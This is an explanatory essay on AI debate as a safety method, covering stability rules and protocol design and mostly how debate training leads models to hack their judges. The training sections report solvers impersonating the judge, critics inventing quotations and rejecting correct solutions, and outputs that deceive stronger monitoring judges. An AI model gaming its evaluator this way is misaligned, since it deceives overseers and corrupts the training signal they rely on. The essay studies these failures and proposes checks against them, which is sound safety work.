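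### Questions unlike any the judge has faced

Dai had raised a broader worry in a discussion of the safety case by Buhl and colleagues. Debaters may ask people questions unlike any they have considered, and they may answer in confusion or need a long time to think. Dai sees philosophy as the general method people use for such questions, and it is slow. People also accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. An accuracy figure from familiar questions may therefore be worthless here, and there is no quick way to replace it.

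The safety case calls for keeping the questions in deployment similar to those in training, and for continuing to train as the deployment questions change. Dai pointed out that strange questions may already appear during training, as debaters experiment with what sways the judge.

Irving agreed with much of this and suggested turning parts of a subject into precise specifications. People would check each specification on familiar questions, and the system would then rely on code and proofs instead of human judgements about unfamiliar ones. Dai replied that nobody can quickly become confident in such a specification. He cited decision theory, which studies how a rational agent should choose, and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction. In both, formal proposals that looked good at first turned out to have flaws.

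They then argued about Newtonian physics, which Irving saw as an example of a theory that is wrong in general but reliable within limits. People knew the range of speeds and sizes over which they had tested it, and signs of trouble appeared long before relativity and quantum mechanics replaced it. A debate might similarly establish that a question falls outside the range where a theory can be trusted, even if it couldn't settle the question. Dai answered that we can see philosophical theories fail on some questions but can't formally describe where they succeed. He also thought that an AI built to answer physics questions with Newton's laws would do badly, especially against an adversary.

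They disagree partly about what happens when a system declines to answer. Irving accepted that his approach limits what people can get from an AI, since the AI may understand the better theory while people can use only the older one. That is tolerable if the system can still answer enough useful questions, but not if survival depends on answers outside the limits, for instance because competing AI systems will act on them. Irving thought there was a reasonable chance of avoiding that situation, though he wasn't confident.

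Another participant in the discussion distinguished questions whose true answers take a lot of work to find from questions that have no true answer and require people to deliberate about what they want. They placed much of ethics in the second group. Irving's rule can apply only to the first group, because without a correct answer the judge has no error rate and ε is undefined.

### Later protocols for debaters with limited computing power

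The later protocol closest to Irving's is in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, where Alice also loses if her argument is too fragile. She divides a claim into parts and says which are true. Bob either shows that a few changes to the parts would overturn the claim or picks one part for the next round.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one, even if he doesn't know which they are. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single false statement may be enough to deceive the judge, and Bob's chance of finding it falls to one in 50. So the rules let him win immediately by pointing out how narrow her majority is.

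The later protocol protects against a dishonest Alice who hides a flaw among many parts, while Irving's rule protects against a judge who can't see the flaw. Because the later protocol takes the judge's answer at the leaf as correct, one mistake can still make a well-supported true claim lose. If Alice honestly lists 66 papers and the judge is wrong about one, a dishonest Bob picks that paper and wins.

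A designer could reduce this danger by choosing the paper at random, running many debates, and checking how often Alice loses. An honest Alice would lose about one debate in 66, while a dishonest Alice would lose about one in four, or one in five if the judge failed to recognise four of her 17 false statements. Telling the two apart is harder in longer debates, because the chance of catching a lie shrinks at every level. With a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, it could be as low as one in 64. The judge's error rate on the leaf questions would then have to be well below 1.6% for the designer to distinguish Alice's lies from the judge's mistakes.

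Neither this protocol nor prover-estimator debate includes Bob's right to rewrite answers. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists combining the two approaches as an open research problem. The goal is to let the estimator in prover-estimator debate block questions that would exploit a systematic human bias, while both sides work with limited computing power.

UK AISI also expects most real arguments to contain at least one step with no backup, such as deciding at the start what a vague question means. Under Irving's rule, Bob can mark that step and defeat any argument that depends on it. UK AISI suspects that accidental mistakes at such steps do less harm than deliberately chosen ones, and asks for a proof that avoiding the deliberate ones requires less stability. If so, a designer might not have to let Bob change whichever answers he likes, and more true claims could win.

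## Training debaters without teaching them to exploit the judge

Irving's rule and the protocols before it assume that the debaters argue well. Debaters learn to do so through reinforcement learning. A model writes many answers or arguments, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The judge usually stays fixed during training, so debaters can still exploit its initial systematic errors at the end.

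### How a judge's error becomes a habit

Suppose a model calls a doubtful step "a standard result" in one solution out of 1,000, and the judge tends to believe it. If each round of training multiplies the odds of using the phrase by 1.5, about half the solutions will contain it after 17 rounds and more than 99% after 30. This can happen even if the model has not learned that the phrase is misleading. Random judge errors don't build up this way because they don't consistently favor the same phrase.

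The usual sign of judge hacking is that the judge's scores keep rising while accuracy against ground truth stays flat or falls. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a clear case in a setting without debate. A small language model answered school mathematics questions, judged its own answers, and trained on its own verdicts. Zhou gave it little room to reason, which kept its accuracy low. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers, the judge's scores didn't inflate.

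If *a* is the model's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and *m* the share of right answers it rejects, then

share accepted − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*.

Training raised *f* from 65% to about 91% and left *a* almost unchanged. The difference *f* − *a* cannot exceed 1 − *a*, so the danger is greatest on questions the model mostly gets wrong. A judge can overrate a model that is right 20% of the time by up to 80 percentage points, but one that is right 90% of the time by at most 10.

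The new mistakes also fooled judges not used in training. A model more than three times as large accepted 77% of the wrong answers, and a panel of three model families accepted 55% even when all three had to agree.

### Adding an opponent

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether a debate opponent prevents a model from learning to exploit the judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts supply the reward. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), had reported that trained debaters made verdicts more accurate, but its debaters argued for answers the researchers had assigned. Kenton and colleagues instead let the model choose its own answer and measured how often that answer was right.

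The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the test questions on its own. The trained model started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it. In each debate, the model wrote a solution as the solver, then read that solution and argued against it as the critic. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. For example, if six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both could reason privately at length, but the critic had to keep its visible argument to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only for measurement, except in one comparison run.

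| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new questions | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the first and last rows (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). The gain is small, and the evidence comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run on true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent. They consider the third column more important. Without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer to use.

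Averaging eight votes reduced the judge's random errors, but the solver trained without a critic still learned to exploit the systematic ones. About 90% of its solutions included comments impersonating the judge or the critic by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the solver didn't develop the same tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed.

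In the runs without a critic, accuracy rose at first and fell only as hacking became dominant. Kenton and colleagues can't fully explain the timing, but one of their experiments may help explain it. When they trained on a fifth of the questions, hacking appeared faster, and skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new questions better than skill at mathematics did. This may be because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while the mathematics needed differs from problem to problem.

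### Scores can hide hacking in a debate

Rising scores are a less reliable warning of judge hacking when there is a critic. The solver's and critic's scores always add up to one, so they can stay level while both sides get better at misleading the judge. If the critic becomes the stronger debater, the solver's score falls even though the judge is being hacked.

Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects, then

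MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 630 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones. Later it accepts 690 and 270. The solver's accuracy hasn't changed, but its acceptance rate has risen from 69% to 96%. The judge's agreement with the truth has fallen from 87% to 72%, only two points above what it would get by accepting everything, and the coefficient has dropped from 0.69 to 0.20. The coefficient would also drop if the critic persuaded the judge to reject right and wrong solutions alike. In the actual experiment, it declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

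### The critic's own judge hacking

Early in training, the critic often admitted that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, because it received more reward when the solver lost. This happened even in runs where it was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble over whether a number in the question should be real or complex. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques full of bold type and capital letters, in which the critic demanded that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

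In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer speeches and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. One plausible reason is that the solver learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions, which disappears when the critic always wins. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

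The solver can still improve when the critic learns to hack the judge. Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained a different model against a weaker judge on easier mathematics. The critic learned to win with spurious criticism, but the solver's accuracy still increased. This can happen if the criticism makes the judge less likely to accept any solution, right or wrong, by about the same amount. Suppose the judge used to accept 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and now accepts 50% and 10%. The judge rejects many more right answers than before, but it is still 40 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, so the solver is still rewarded for being right.

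### Does the word limit remove sound criticism?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a short limit could prevent the critic from explaining a subtle flaw. Their runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar peak accuracy, which suggests that 50 words were usually enough for these problems. The critic could search for an error in private for as long as it needed and then name the faulty line. But competition mathematics suits short critiques unusually well. Explaining why an experiment doesn't support its conclusion may take several paragraphs. The researchers couldn't fairly test the value of longer critiques because the critic hacked the judge when there was no limit.

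Brown-Cohen and Kenton respond to the worry about the critic's conduct by arguing that only the solver's first answer matters, since they discard the critic after training. They accept that the critic may lie, and compare it to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. On this view, the critic's advantage makes the test conservative, because a solution has to be overwhelmingly convincing to win. They concede that subtle flaws may still stay hidden because of the word limit.

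Their reply works better for filtering answers than for training. If the judge is too harsh, a company that uses debate only to screen finished answers loses some good ones. But training depends on which answers do better than others. Suppose a right answer that is hard to explain survives the critic 30% of the time, and a tidy wrong answer survives 40% of the time. Training then moves the solver towards the wrong answer, even though the judge is harsh on both. So the test is usefully conservative only if harsh criticism reduces the survival rate of wrong answers at least as much as that of right ones. That seems to have held for these mathematics problems, but each new kind of task needs its own measurement.

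An alternative is to leave the critic untrained, so that it never learns to exaggerate. The evidence is mixed. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then picking the ones that did best with the judge. On coding problems, picking solutions the judge liked lowered accuracy without a critic. Adding an untrained critic reversed this, and also picking the most effective critiques gave no measurable further gain. But the main experiment used only 28 questions, and picking from existing outputs can't produce a trick that a model learns on one question and reuses on others.

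Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that fixed critics did no better than no critic. Wu and colleagues also found in *RLAC* (2026) that trained critics were more effective than fixed ones, in a system that verifies what the critic says. Verification reduces the reward for exaggeration, so where it is possible, it may restrain critics better than a word limit.

### Judge ability and the gap between judge and model

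*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to determine whether judges are easiest to hack when the model has become more capable than they are, or whether the judge's own ability matters more. The first would mean that designers should watch the gap between the two, and the second that a better judge is worth having even for a weak model. The study used 12 pairings of small models and judges on school mathematics, with no debate opponent. These are some of the results for the smallest model, which started at 33% accuracy.

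| Judge | Answers accepted, before → after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% |

Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were less deeply fooled (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the gap between judge and model was weaker and could have been due to chance. In one comparison chosen in advance, the judge in the pairing with the larger gap was fooled 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the gap determined how soon judges are fooled. But a larger gap in this experiment mostly means the judge is further ahead of the model. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved about as many problems as that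 model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people judging systems that know more than they do. Wang also acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from the effect of the gap.

Size alone is a poor guide to a judge's ability. Three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from different developers, came to accept 37%, 67% and 85% of the wrong answers they would originally have rejected. In Wang's control runs, training on true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge caused that model's flat accuracy. The smaller model made no detectable progress even with true answers, so its flat accuracy doesn't show that the judge was the cause.

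Kenton and colleagues tested a judge much weaker than the model by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The solver without an opponent hacked this judge sooner, and a single critique protected it less than it had protected the normal judge. Letting the solver reply to the critique restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and one critique. But the speeches got worse. The critic invented quotations, and the solver answered in capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. An extra round can therefore make the verdict more accurate but the debaters less honest.

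A critic helps only if the judge uses its criticism. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on code and logic puzzles, without training any of the models. They scored the judges so that recognising wrong answers counted as much as recognising right ones. In three pairings, adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two.

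In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. One of these judges did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Because the pairings that lacked a better critic also lacked a judge that reliably checked objections, the experiment can't show whether either is enough alone. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than its later replies.

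Kenton and colleagues found that knowing the truth and getting the judge to accept it are separate skills. A critic they trained to say whether a solution was right learned to do this well. Another, trained to bring the judge to the right verdict, improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or its votes were too noisy. A judge like the one who trusts outdated documentation would also be hard to bring to the right verdict.

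### What carries over to human judges

These experiments show that training can lead a model to find and habitually exploit a fixed judge's systematic errors. This should also happen with human judges, because the training algorithm needs only a score that is consistently wrong. The particular habits are less likely to carry over. A person would probably notice a solution that pretends to be the judge, but might be swayed by padding, as the detective debates suggest. Human judges could also learn to discount a new trick once told about it, whereas the judges in these experiments never changed.

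Direct evidence about people is thin and disputed. In a 2025 paper, Wen and colleagues reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people but no more accurate. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on the ICLR Blogposts site, reexamines the code. In the reading task, the program cut the stories so short that about 87% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the model that supplied the reward wasn't given the stories. Training could therefore teach a model only to sound right. After the reviewers fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the settings and didn't repeat the tests with people. They still think the general risk is real.

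The judge also had an advantage in mathematics that it won't have in many debates, because it could solve two thirds of the problems without help and every problem had a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges will find it harder on subjective questions to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones. Their debates also had only one or two replies and never broke a problem down into leaf questions, so they don't test whether recursive debate would help.

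In a large training run, a model rather than a person would judge most debates. If the model learns by imitating human verdicts, it will copy human biases and add mistakes of its own. Suppose people are wrong on 5% of questions, and the model copies those mistakes and also gets wrong another 3% that people would have judged correctly. Comparing its verdicts with human ones reveals only the 3%. Debaters can exploit all 8%, and training will push them toward the errors that are easiest to exploit.

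Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect existing AI systems to act as judges in training new ones, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. Human error would still matter, because an auditor who shares a mistaken belief with the judge would approve debates that exploit that belief.

### Checks for a training run

Developers can run some checks before training starts. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers on the intended task, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Picking the best of many outputs, as Arcadia Alignment did, can reveal some judge hacking early, but it costs about $500 per question, so it suits small samples. If accuracy falls as the judge's scores rise in this test, longer training will probably make the problem worse.

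The most informative check during training is a set of questions with known answers that neither the judge nor the training algorithm ever sees. The designer should record separately how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of accepted wrong answers from 20% to 30%, the designer needs about 300 wrong answers at each of the two points compared. If the model is right three quarters of the time, that means about 1,200 questions. The questions should resemble the real task as closely as possible. If a model judges in place of people, the designer also needs new human verdicts on recent debates, because agreement on early debates is weak evidence of agreement on the arguments that training has produced since.

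For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest comparing the judge with a more powerful one that takes no part in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. When the training judge gave scores without reasoning first, its scores rose while the stronger judge's fell, which exposed the hacking. When the training judge did reason first, the trained models scored well with both judges, partly by producing outputs that deceived both. Some of these outputs also fooled a third model, GPT-4.1. The training judges had learned from the stronger judge's verdicts, so they may have picked up its weaknesses. Falling scores from the stronger judge are good evidence of hacking, but rising scores may only mean that the model is fooling both judges.

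Zhou found that when a judge can solve the problem itself, it helps to make the judge write down its own answer before using the one it is judging. With this requirement, the judge accepted about 1% of the hacked wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recalculate the answer. On harder coding problems, the same requirement made a weak judge worse because its own solutions were mostly wrong. It may also help people less on questions beyond their knowledge. Participants in the main study by Recchia and colleagues recorded their own estimates first and still grew more confident in GPT-4's mistakes.

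Reading transcripts reveals tricks that don't show up in averages, such as impersonating the judge, fabricating quotations or never conceding a point, and shows whether the judge has stopped checking claims for itself. But many hacked answers look ordinary. In one of Wang's examples, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, the model gives the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepts it. A reader who looks only for a manipulative style would miss this error, so at least some of the sampled answers need checking step by step.

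These checks have to start early. In the DeepMind runs without a critic, impersonation had spread to about 90% of solutions within the first third of training. The designer should save copies of the model along the way, to have an earlier version to return to when a check fails. It also helps to have debaters from different stages of training play each other, which shows when they stop improving. When Kenton and colleagues did this, the critic had stopped clearly improving about a quarter of the way through training and the solver at about 40%. Once improvement levels off, further training offers little benefit and gives the debaters more time to develop new tricks.
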